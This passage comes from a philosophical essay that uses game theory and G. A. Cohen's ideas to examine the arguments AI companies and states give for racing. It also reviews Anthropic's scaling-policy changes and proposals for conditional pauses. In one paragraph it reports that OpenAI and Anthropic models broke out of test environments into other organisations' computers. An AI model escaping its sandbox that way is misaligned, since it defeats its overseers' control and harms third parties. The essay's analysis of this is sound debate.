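America does better by racing whether China refrains (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1), and the same is true of China. So "because they will" isn't either side's real reason for racing. If either side asked, "Would you stop if we did?", the other's honest answer would be no, because it would welcome the chance to win.

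The second is called an assurance game, or sometimes a trust dilemma. Here winning alone is worse than mutual restraint, perhaps because even the winner might lose control of what it builds.

| | China refrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America refrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| America races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now America wants to do whatever China does. If China refrains, America gets 4 by refraining and 3 by racing. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 1 by refraining. "Because they will" is therefore a real reason to race in this game, and America can honestly answer its rival's question with "Yes, if we could be sure of you."

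Refraining is better for America if it thinks China is more likely than not to refrain. Let *p* be the chance that China refrains. If America refrains, its expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. If it races, its expected payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The first is larger when *p* is more than one half. At 60 percent, for example, America can expect 2.8 from refraining and 2.6 from racing. At 40 percent, it can expect 2.2 from refraining and 2.4 from racing, so it should race.

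The threshold depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman, who think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, give each side 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival refrains, the expected payoff is 10*p* for refraining and 1 + *p* for racing, so a state should refrain if *p* is more than about 11 percent. The threshold is this low mainly because mutual restraint is worth 10, which reflects how dangerous they think even a successful race would be. A government that is less afraid of winning would need to be much more confident that its rival would refrain.

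Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs until it is almost an assurance game. They lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because racing makes a catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because victory may not bring the domination that racers expect. Mutual restraint is still worth 3 to each side, so neither side gains by racing if the other holds back, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

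Racing isn't strictly dominant on those numbers, but it is never worse than refraining. It ties if the rival refrains and yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival races, so a state with the slightest doubt about its rival would race. It would have a reason to refrain only if winning alone were *worse* than mutual restraint, or if its own restraint made its rival's more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that restraint would have this effect, but the payoffs don't include it.

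People who disagree about racing may therefore disagree only about the cell where their side wins alone. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports that President Trump, when asked whether the industry should slow down, said America was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. The Chinese experts in Chen's article replied that a winner would still face the same dangers as everyone else. Trump's remark fits the first game better and the experts' reply fits the second, though people losing a race have their own motives for saying that victory isn't worth much.

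The two countries may not even be playing the same game. If America has the payoffs of the assurance game and China has those of the prisoner's dilemma, China will race whatever happens, and America's best reply is to race too. So America has to know what China wants as well as what it is likely to do. Asking won't settle it, because a state that would race in any case gains most if its rival stops, and so has every reason to answer "yes, of course we would." (Whether a pledge to stop if others stop can be made believable is a separate problem.)

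### Following one's aims and ending up worse

In the prisoner's dilemma above, both sides finish with 2 when they could have had 3, though neither has miscalculated. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls a theory about how to act *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, the aims it gives each of them will be achieved less well than if none of them had. A person successfully follows a theory when he does the thing, of all those he could do, that best achieves the aims it gives him. America and China each do the best they can for their own people, given what the other does, and as a result both peoples are less safe than if neither had done so.

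The same pattern can arise when the aims are unselfish. Parfit finds it in ordinary morality, which gives us special duties to our own children, colleagues and fellow citizens. If two governments each did their duty to their own citizens, both populations could end up worse off than if both governments had neglected it.

Parfit denies that a theory with such results refutes itself. He imagines altruists telling a group of self-interested people that the altruists are better off, even by the standards of self-interest. The self-interested people reply that each altruist has done worse for himself than he could have, and has merely been lucky in his companions. Their own bad luck is that "in our group, there are no fools." Each person gains by following self-interest, which fails only as an answer to how everybody should act. If these people had to choose a code of conduct to teach in schools,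 it would be in each person's interest to vote against teaching self-interest.

An official in Washington could reason the same way. He might believe that America should race as long as there is no agreement, and also that neither country should race under a single rule for both, if he could choose one. These positions are consistent. He would be confused only if he thought that because racing is America's best move, a world in which everyone races must be good for America.

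The assurance game is different, because each side does the best it can for itself, given what the other does, whether both refrain or both race, so successfully following their own aims can lead to either outcome. Parfit describes a coordination problem of this kind, in which people who all aim at the best outcome each do the best they can, given what the others do, and still miss it. He calls their theory indeterminate rather than self-defeating, since following it successfully neither ensures the best outcome nor prevents it.

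Parfit's work on shared aims bears on the better-hands version of the argument. He shows that a theory that gives everyone the same aims can't be directly collectively self-defeating, because if everyone together brings about the best outcome, nobody could have done better by acting differently. But two companies that both sincerely want humanity to come through safely could still end up racing, each correct that stopping alone would make things worse. Good intentions on both sides would not be enough to end the race, because the companies would have to stop together.

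Parfit also doubts that two-sided prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life. In a true one, neither side's choice can influence the other's. Writers often gave the arms race between America and the Soviet Union as an example, and he accepts that secret research may have been one, since each side had to choose before learning what the other had done. The production of weapons fits less well, because each side can see what the other is doing and will have to decide again next year. If one side's restraint now may lead the other to show restraint later, racing is no longer obviously the better choice, even for a selfish state. He says the same of groups small enough for each member to influence the others, giving nations and business corporations as examples.

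The AI race has both features. Companies can see one another's products and data centres, and they make new decisions every few months, so one company's restraint could affect the others. But they can't see one another's unreleased models, and only this hidden part of the race comes close to the dilemma commentators usually describe.

### Do the differences between rivals matter?

The race argument doesn't become inconsistent when a rival makes it too. Two strangers who share a cabin might each sleep with a knife under his pillow because he has seen the other's. Each can explain himself truthfully, accept the other's explanation and keep his knife. But he can't treat the other's knife as proof that the other man is a murderer. Similarly, an American who regards his own country's racing as prudence needs a further reason to regard China's as aggression.

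Americans can also point out that they can vote their government out, sue it, and criticise it in newspapers it doesn't control, while the Chinese mostly can't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Altman and Amodei think a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI first. If a free country is much less likely than an authoritarian one to abuse such power, the two sides' arguments have the same form but differ in strength, as in the case of the generals and the Lithuanians.

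Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable if America stayed a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. If superintelligence could overpower any foreign army, the few people who controlled it could also overpower their fellow citizens, which would make a coup far easier. A project racing to build it would have to work in secret, with little oversight from the public or its representatives. The better-hands version compares America and China as they are now, but it should compare what each would become once a few of its people had such a weapon. The comparison might still favour America, but by less than its admirers assume.

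Good intentions are harder to show a rival than good institutions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, proposes that once America is clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal: America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. A Chinese official would want to know what could make America keep that promise after winning, when it could break it without consequences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a rival who gets no convincing answer has an incentive to start a war before the other side finishes building superintelligence.

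The differences also matter less against the self-protection version. Even if an American victory would be better for the world than a Chinese one, the Chinese might still have reason to fear it and might not be obliged to wait for it. Empires have often told the people they ruled that they governed them better than anyone else would, and few of us think those people were obliged to submit even where this was true. An American could be right about which victory would be better and still have to admit that his rival has an argument for racing too.

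### Can a racer condemn a rival for racing?

Racers sometimes blame a rival for racing, as well as predicting that it will. In *Casting the First Stone*, Cohen asks when a person has the standing to condemn someone else's act, even if the act was wrong. He describes two replies that can silence a critic. With "Look who's talking", the accused says that the critic has done something similar or worse. With "You're involved in it yourself", the accused says that the critic shares responsibility for the act, for instance because the critic left the accused no reasonable alternative or provided the means to do it.

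A Chinese developer can make both replies when an American company condemns it for racing. The American company is racing too, and its racing may have convinced the Chinese developer that it had no choice. If the Chinese developer learned from the American company's models, the American company also supplied some of the means. But supplying them unwillingly doesn't take away its right to condemn, just as a man whose gun was stolen by a murderer can still condemn the murder.

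China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), an editorial in a state-run newspaper, made the first kind of reply to American complaints about distillation. Its headline described the alleged paradox as "blame China but distill its models". The charge, if true, embarrasses American critics of distillation, but it doesn't show that distillation is acceptable. A similar charge against critics of racing wouldn't show that racing is acceptable either. Two people may both deserve condemnation even if neither has standing to condemn the other, and someone from a country with no advanced AI companies could condemn them both.

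A racer that lacks the standing to condemn a rival for racing can still comment on what the rival does. Cohen distinguishes condemning an act from merely saying that it was wrong, and forecasting an act requires even less standing. The self-protection version of the argument needs only the forecast. A state that lacks the standing to blame China for racing may still be right that China will race, and right to prepare for it. A racer can also condemn a rival for doing things that the racer doesn't do. For example, a company that tests its models thoroughly before release can condemn a rival that skips the tests, even though both are racing.

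Quarrels about standing can go on indefinitely. A later article with the same main title, *Casting the First Stone*, applies Cohen's question to Cohen himself. It argues that he criticized Israel's condemnation without grounds and out of anger, and therefore had no standing to do so. Governments could trade such replies for years without discussing whether anybody should be building superintelligence.

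People in the race can avoid the charge of hypocrisy by condemning themselves along with their rivals. Some company heads come close to this when they say the whole industry is moving too fast, which is more honest than blaming only China. But anyone who says nobody should be racing, and keeps racing, has conceded that racing needs a justification, and rivals may ask for it.

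## How can a racer answer a demand to justify racing?

Cohen considers how the rich might answer when the poor ask them why they would work less at a higher tax. Racers give most of the same answers. They add that everyone is safer if they do the building, that they would stop if others did, and that they are asking for laws to restrain the whole industry.

### Three kinds of speaker

Cohen sorts the talented rich by how they rank three arrangements: working as hard as now at 40 percent tax, working as hard as now at 60 percent, and working less at 60 percent. They all like the first best. In the *bluff* case, a person would rather keep working as hard at 60 percent than cut back, so she isn't telling the truth when she says a tax rise would make her work less. In the *standard* case, she really would cut back, although she would still be much better off than other people if she didn't. In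 the *special burden* case, she would also cut back, but only because working that hard at 60 percent would leave her worse off than others. Cohen's example is an overworked surgeon whose life would be miserable without the money.

| | A rich person facing a higher tax | A racer facing a call to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Says she would work less, but wouldn't | Says it would race on or move abroad, but would comply |
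| Standard | Would work less, though she could carry on and still be much better off than others | Would race on, though it could slow down and still be rich and secure |
| Special burden | Would work less, because carrying on would leave her worse off than others | Would race on, because slowing down would ruin it or leave it at a rival's mercy |

People in the standard and special burden cases rank the three arrangements in the same order, so we can't tell from their choices which case they are in. Likewise, we can't tell from a company's refusal to slow down what it would lose by doing so, and we still have to find that out.

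Cohen doesn't object to the surgeon's extra pay. It makes up for a harder life, so on a sensible view of equality she isn't better off than other people. He thinks such cases are uncommon, because jobs that require talent are mostly more satisfying than other jobs.

Bluffing is hard to prove. Altman may have been bluffing when he said that OpenAI might leave Europe, or he may have meant it and then changed his mind. Cohen notes that some philosophers distinguish threats from warnings. On their view, a speaker is only warning if he would do what he says even if saying it gave him no leverage. By that standard, even a kidnapper who likes children, and would rather keep the child than give it back for nothing, is only warning the parents, but he still has to justify keeping the child. A company that proves it isn't bluffing has shown that its prediction is true, but it likewise still has to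 justify doing what it predicts.

### "We can't stop"

AI companies can stop for a while. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, mentions only a pause in some evaluations. Either way, the pause was partial and short, and OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Still, companies that paused work after an accident could also do so beforehand, to prevent one.

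A chief executive may reply that investors wouldn't accept a long pause. Anthropic's investors, at least, couldn't forbid one. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the arrangements in the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. A trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board. A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders could still sell their shares or refuse to buy more, which would hurt a company that needs a great deal of money for chips, but the founders would be free to decide whether to accept that.

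Employees may be a tighter constraint. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. This showed that a board can fail to change a company's course even when it has the legal power to do so, though the dispute wasn't officially about slowing down. But the staff were free to choose otherwise. If each person at a company says that he can't stop it because the others wouldn't follow, then together they are unwilling to stop it rather than unable, like the large band of kidnappers.

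Anthropic has made a narrower claim of inability. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) cites a report by the think tank RAND on how to protect models from theft. According to the report, security meant to withstand the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. This may well be right, but a company that can't build very powerful AI securely can still refrain from building it.

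### "Stopping would cost us too much"

Cohen reprints a 1943 American advertisement that invites the reader to write to a prisoner of war and explain why he didn't buy his share of war bonds. The reader might start by telling Joe, the prisoner, that his own old topcoat was getting threadbare, but he should cross that out, because Joe is shivering in a damp cell. Wanting a new coat is a perfectly good reason not to buy bonds until one has to give that reason to somebody who has lost much more.

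A racer could try writing a similar letter to someone who might die if the racer's AI went wrong. "We would have lost market share" is rather like the topcoat excuse. "We would have gone bankrupt, and thousands of people would have lost their jobs" is a better justification, and "our country would have been conquered" is better still. So the special burden answer is strongest for a state with a dangerous enemy and weakest for a company that would only be less rich.

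Even a racer with no special burden can say that everyone may, within limits, give their own interests more weight than a stranger's. Scheffler calls this permission an agent-centred prerogative. Cohen accepts it but doubts that it is broad enough to justify great wealth alongside great poverty.

The prerogative to give one's own life extra weight also seems unlikely to justify an AI company's racing. Suppose that one company's racing adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that everybody dies. With eight billion people alive, that is eight million deaths on average. If the company has 5,000 employees and each may count his own life a hundred times as heavily as a stranger's, their lives together weigh as much as 500,000 strangers' lives. Slowing down wouldn't kill the employees, and even if it did, 500,000 is far fewer than eight million.

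A government has more to weigh against the danger of racing. Suppose that holding back would give a rival a one percent chance of killing all 340 million of the government's citizens, an expected 3.4 million deaths. If the government may count its citizens three times as heavily as foreigners, those deaths are equivalent to 10.2 million foreign deaths. The danger from its own racing, weighted in the same way, is equivalent to about 8.7 million, so it may race. These numbers are invented, and most people who fear a Chinese victory fear domination, which is much harder than a massacre to weigh against extinction.

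Much of the burden of slowing down also comes from doing it alone. Someone might object to Cohen that it is too much to ask a doctor to work for a third of what she could earn. He replies that we should imagine her strain if other doctors were accepting similar pay, because he is describing an egalitarian society, not one unusually heroic doctor. Suppose, likewise, that an AI company would make $60 billion next year if everyone raced, $10 billion if it alone slowed down, and $50 billion if they all did. Slowing down would cost it $50 billion if it acted alone, but only $10 billion if the others slowed down too. If it opposes a rule that would slow everyone, it can't cite the $50 billion loss.

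### "You would do the same in our place"

The rich might tell the poor that anyone in their position would feel as the rich do. Cohen imagines a poor man replying that neither of them really knows this. Some rich people don't take everything the market will give them, and he hopes he wouldn't either, particularly if he remembered being poor. Besides, a slave need not be impressed when his master says that the slave would also have kept slaves if he had been born a master. In a footnote Cohen recommends an answer to white South Africans who said that opponents of apartheid would see things differently if they were in white South Africans' position: "Quite: I'm sure it does blind one's vision."

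A racer who makes this argument to a rival has a better case than the slaveholder, because the rival is in the same position and is doing the same thing. That may be enough to stop the rival from complaining, but it gives no justification to the billions of people who aren't building AI and would share the consequences.

Some people in the racers' position have chosen differently. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan quotes him asking other researchers whether they should "put your head down because ‘it's happening anyway’" or call for different conditions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, though he kept his OpenAI shares.

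Coxon's choice was easier in some ways, because much less depends on one researcher than on a chief executive. But it also suggests why the racers' claim might be true of chief executives and still be no defence. People who would refuse to race tend not to found AI companies, and those who change their minds tend to leave. So if everyone left at the top would race, that may be more because of who stays than because the position requires it.

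### "It's safer if we build it"

Nolan reports that Coxon said Anthropic's staff are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival will be as responsible as they are. Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with parts of his account. Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he adds that he believes Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

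Hubinger isn't contradicting himself by working there. A 10 percent risk is bad, but it is better than 20 percent, and someone who thinks his company makes that difference has a reason to stay. But he owes the rest of us an estimate of what the risk would be without his company, and some account of how he arrived at it.

A person who cared more about a safe outcome than about winning would, for example, give his safety methods to his competitors so that their models would be safe too, and he would be willing to help a safer rival win. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The promise would typically take effect if the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The promise is admirable, but OpenAI would decide which rivals were safety-conscious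 enough to deserve its help, and a company in a race is unlikely to think well of its competitors.

The builder would also have to stay safer even when that put it at a disadvantage. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His account counts in the company's favour because he was criticising it at the time, but he had seen only four months of its work. He feared what would happen later, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead.

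### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once gave the public a way to check whether it would make such a sacrifice. In September 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. If it couldn't rule out such an ability, it would have to guard the model more closely against misuse and theft. If the stricter security wasn't ready, Anthropic would not train another model that was equally or more capable. It would monitor the models already in training and pause training if one became as capable. As a last resort it would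 delete a model, though it expected to need this rarely.

An escape clause in a footnote said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". That is the no-difference version of the race argument, almost word for word. Anthropic added that it would then acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own systems, and press the US government to act. The clause had become broader over time. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the 2023 policy had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a race against a reckless bad actor who was about to cause a global catastrophe.

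On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which the danger to the world depends on what all the developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is the better-hands version of the argument. It relies on the claim that Anthropic's restraint could make things worse, rather than the old footnote's claim that it would make little difference.

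Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The old clause would have released the company from its commitment only when a careless rival had reached a threshold or was about to. In 2026 Anthropic released itself earlier, based on a forecast. Its competitors could then cite it as another company that will build regardless.

The company gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the matter, partly because more powerful models appeared before such studies were finished. The federal government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. And some of the safeguards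 that the policy would eventually require might be impossible without collective action.

Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections whatever its competitors did, but it turned the more demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and grade itself on them, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The company may still go ahead partly on the no-difference argument, that its models add little to the danger others are creating, but it must make that argument in the report, which its board and the trust that elects most of the board must approve.

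Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic used to start from a high standard and could lower it if its competitors didn't match it. Now it starts from a lower standard and will raise it only if they raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

Their first reaction was "rather negative". They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought that a pause would have been a credible alarm, and might have moved governments to act when a published report would not. And they worried that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks, would weaken their promises without becoming more open. On reflection they became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and if it had retained both the promise and the escape clause, it would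 have been tempted to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise one won't follow.

Others saw a broken promise, as in PC Gamer's headline *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Some critics had distrusted the promise long before. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, on the forum LessWrong, includes the complaint that Anthropic's presentation was misleading because the policy didn't strictly require a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, partly agreed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he notes that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but admits it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

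The image comes from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A man who can untie himself whenever he likes may be sincere, but being tied up doesn't prove it. Anthropic released itself from its promise before keeping it meant giving anything up, so we never learned whether it would have paused. Critics therefore can't show that it would have broken the promise under pressure, though the release also removed the best evidence its defenders might have had that it would keep one.

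### "We would stop if others did"

The new policy does promise delays for "highly capable" models, but those promises depend on what competitors do. These are models that could do or greatly speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields that matter to international security.

| If Anthropic has | Then it promises to |
|---|---|
| such a model, now or imminently, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
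| strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | delay as needed until it is at least as safe as they are |
| strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could copy at similar or lower cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The race argument is about a different situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, or nobody can tell whether one is. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that situation. One reckless competitor is enough to free it from delaying, and so is not knowing whether there is one, because the second promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence. Later versions added that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which it described as a clarification, but this addition doesn't commit the company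 to anything.

Other company heads have made similar offers in conversation. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country also paused, and he said he thought so. Amodei, on stage with Hassabis the same week, said China was the obstacle. He said that if America stopped selling it chips, the question would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. He didn't mention OpenAI, Meta or xAI, which would also have to agree.

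Conditional promises have a weakness even when everyone is sincere. Suppose three companies each promise to stop once they have strong evidence that the other two have stopped. All three could then race forever without breaking their promises, because none of them would see the others stop. This is the assurance game again, with each company waiting for the others.

A better promise would take effect automatically once enough others had made it. Treaties often work this way. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, came into force only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A government could sign without any risk of being bound alone. AI companies could similarly promise to stop as soon as every developer on a named list had signed the same text and inspectors had confirmed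 that all of them were ready. This wouldn't persuade a company that doesn't want to stop at all, and it could be slow. Kyoto took more than seven years to come into force, and the United States never ratified it.

Karnofsky thinks some of Anthropic's competitors are like that. He writes that companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He adds that a company in the lead can most credibly propose a joint slowdown, which suggests a good way to tell who is sincere. A company is risking something if it proposes a slowdown while it is ahead, names the companies that would have to join, and says what evidence would satisfy it. It could also prepare to stop by making a stop easy to verify, for example by letting inspectors into its data centres before anyone else does. A company that didn't intend to stop would be slow to do this.

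### "We are asking for rules that bind us too"

In his 2015 email to Musk about starting a laboratory, Altman also wrote that "Obviously" they would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". An honest racer has good reason to say this. If no company can stop on its own, one that wants to stop should welcome a law that stops everyone.

The companies' record on regulation is mixed. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophes, arguing that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill's enforcement, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53,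 which became law and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A company can honestly support regulation while opposing a particular bill, since many bills are bad, but after opposing a few it should be able to name one it would accept.

Williams and Freund press this point against Anthropic, arguing that if the trouble is a collective action problem, by the company's own logic it should push much harder for strong regulation than it has. They allow that the political climate makes this difficult. Nolan reports that OpenAI's Pachocki favours both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that would hold every company to a more considered pace. Coxon went further than either company. According to CTech, he wrote that preventing a global race could take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

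Congress has given the companies specific proposals to support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major ones, none of which had become law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government demand limits on how fast capabilities grow. This is close to what an American company has been asking for if it says it would slow down if its American competitors had to. If it lobbied for such a limit, we would have good reason to believe it. Neither proposal would bind a Chinese company, so someone who races out of fear of China could ask for a treaty first, but would then have to work for one.

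A racer proves less by signing a weaker agreement. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that the agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate".

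It also matters whom a rule would restrain. The leading companies would lose the most from a limit on the most advanced models, so a leader who supports one is offering to give something up. Controls on selling chips to China, which Amodei has supported for years, restrain chip makers and Chinese developers but not Anthropic. Supporting them doesn't show that he is willing to be restrained himself, though they may be a good idea and his arguments for them may be sincere.

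Rivals can sometimes act together without waiting for a law. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government about them. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. On 5 December they published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, saying they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. These two fierce competitors agreed on how to handle a dangerous discovery without a treaty or any promise from a Chinese company. But keeping a finding quiet is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing its research, and the statement did not announce the pause that the agency had reportedly requested.

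## Does failing the test count against the argument?

Suppose a racer has no good answer when people ask him to justify racing, so the race argument fails Cohen's test when he makes it. He can still say that this embarrasses him but doesn't weaken the argument. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Neither condition depends on who is speaking, just as a warning that alcohol damages the liver is true even when it comes from a drunk.

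Cohen doesn't dispute this, and grants that even the kidnapper's argument may be sound. So if failing the test counts against an argument, the fault must be something other than unsoundness.

### Sound, permissible and comprehensively justified

People who call an argument "justified" may be answering any of three questions.

| Question | Paying the ransom | Letting AI companies race, if they can't justify racing |
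|---|---|---|
| Is the argument sound? | Yes | Yes, if its premises are true and its conclusion follows |
| May someone act on its conclusion? | Yes, the parents may pay | Possibly, if every other choice open to a legislature is worse |
| Is the conduct it predicts justified too? | No | No |

An argument that fails the test can't give a comprehensive justification, so the answer in the last row is "no". Failing the test doesn't settle the answers in the other two rows.

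The last row matters more to a racer than to the parents, because a racer's conclusion is about his own conduct. The kidnapper's conclusion is about what the parents should do, so they can accept it without condoning the kidnapping. Cohen observes that the poor need a justification only for *accepting* the inequality that the incentive argument defends, while the rich need one for *imposing* it. A racer needs both kinds because, although he can accept whatever his rivals would do without him, he has to justify whatever he is still leading them to do.

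People don't lose their permission to deal with a problem because they helped cause it. An arsonist who repents may break into a neighbour's shed to get a hose, because the fire justifies this as much for him as for anyone else. But he can't use the fire to justify pouring on more petrol. Similarly, a company that helped start the race might now be permitted to build if it had no control over whether its rivals raced and its own building made people safer, though it would still be accountable for what it did earlier.

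A speaker may also predict his own conduct in good faith. Commenting on Holbo's post, a reader named Neil gave the example of a smoker who opposes a cut in cigarette tax because he knows he would smoke more. The smoker makes his own minor premise true, yet his argument isn't shameful. He wants help in resisting a weakness, and he would suffer most of the harm from giving in to it. A chief executive who says "We will race unless a law stops us, so pass the law" argues like this smoker. If he says "We will race whatever the law says, so don't pass it", he cites the same weakness as a reason to leave him alone, and other people would suffer much of the harm.

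A failure of community also doesn't always mean that somebody has acted unjustly. Vrousalis discusses an example from Cohen's last book, in which people who start out equal all freely enter a lottery that makes a few of them very rich. Cohen finds no injustice in the result, but he thinks the winners' luck cuts them off from the life everyone else shares. Vrousalis asks why a lack of community should defeat Rawls's theory of justice when it merely conflicts with Cohen's own. Whatever the answer, a critic who wants to show that racing is *wrong* needs a moral premise that the test doesn't supply, such as that nobody may endanger other people's lives without a good enough reason.

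### What may a legislator do?

A senator with no connection to the AI industry might believe that if Congress limited the training of powerful models, American companies would move the work abroad and Chinese companies would carry on. She may vote against the limit for that reason. If a constituent complains that the companies ought not to behave that way, she can agree and say they will do it anyway. But she shouldn't tell him that the whole arrangement is justified, because it includes conduct she herself thinks is indefensible.

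Her position differs from the parents' because they can't do much about the kidnapper, whereas Congress can do a great deal about American companies. It can license them, fine them, or ban them from exporting their models and chips. She should ask how far Congress could change the companies' plans before she treats those plans as a fact. Congress has much less power over Chinese companies, though the US government can negotiate with China's.

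People may also refuse to act on a sound argument of this kind. Cohen imagines poor voters who believe they would end up poorer if taxes on the rich rose, but who vote for the higher taxes anyway because they don't want to condone what the rich are doing. He thinks this needn't be irrational, and compares it to low-paid workers often staying on strike so long that the extra wages couldn't make up for the pay they lose. It would be silly to refuse to walk around a mountain out of anger at it, but the rich are people, and one can ask them for their reasons.

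The senator has less freedom to refuse than the poor voters do, because the voters are risking their own money. If she blocked a careful company out of indignation and a careless one got there first, people who never shared her indignation would suffer. She would have a better reason to refuse if her refusal might make the companies back down.

### The gnomes of Zurich

The test also presupposes a community. If rivals don't owe each other justification, it's unsurprising that they can't provide one. British ministers didn't expect one from the "gnomes of Zurich", the foreign bankers they tried to placate. Cohen contrasts these bankers with a community's own members, whom it shouldn't have to placate. If their demands are justified, the community should meet them for that reason.

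Calling people gnomes can also exclude them from a community they belong to. Harold Wilson's government struggled for three years to support the pound, then had to devalue it from $2.80 to $2.40 in November 1967. Part of the pressure came from ordinary traders, including British firms that paid their foreign bills early and brought their export earnings home late. A minister could properly have asked those firms to explain themselves. Talk of gnomes drew attention away from them, much as "China will build it anyway" draws attention away from the American companies that are building it too.

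The test doesn't settle who belongs in a community with whom, so anyone applying it to the AI race has to ask this about each relationship.

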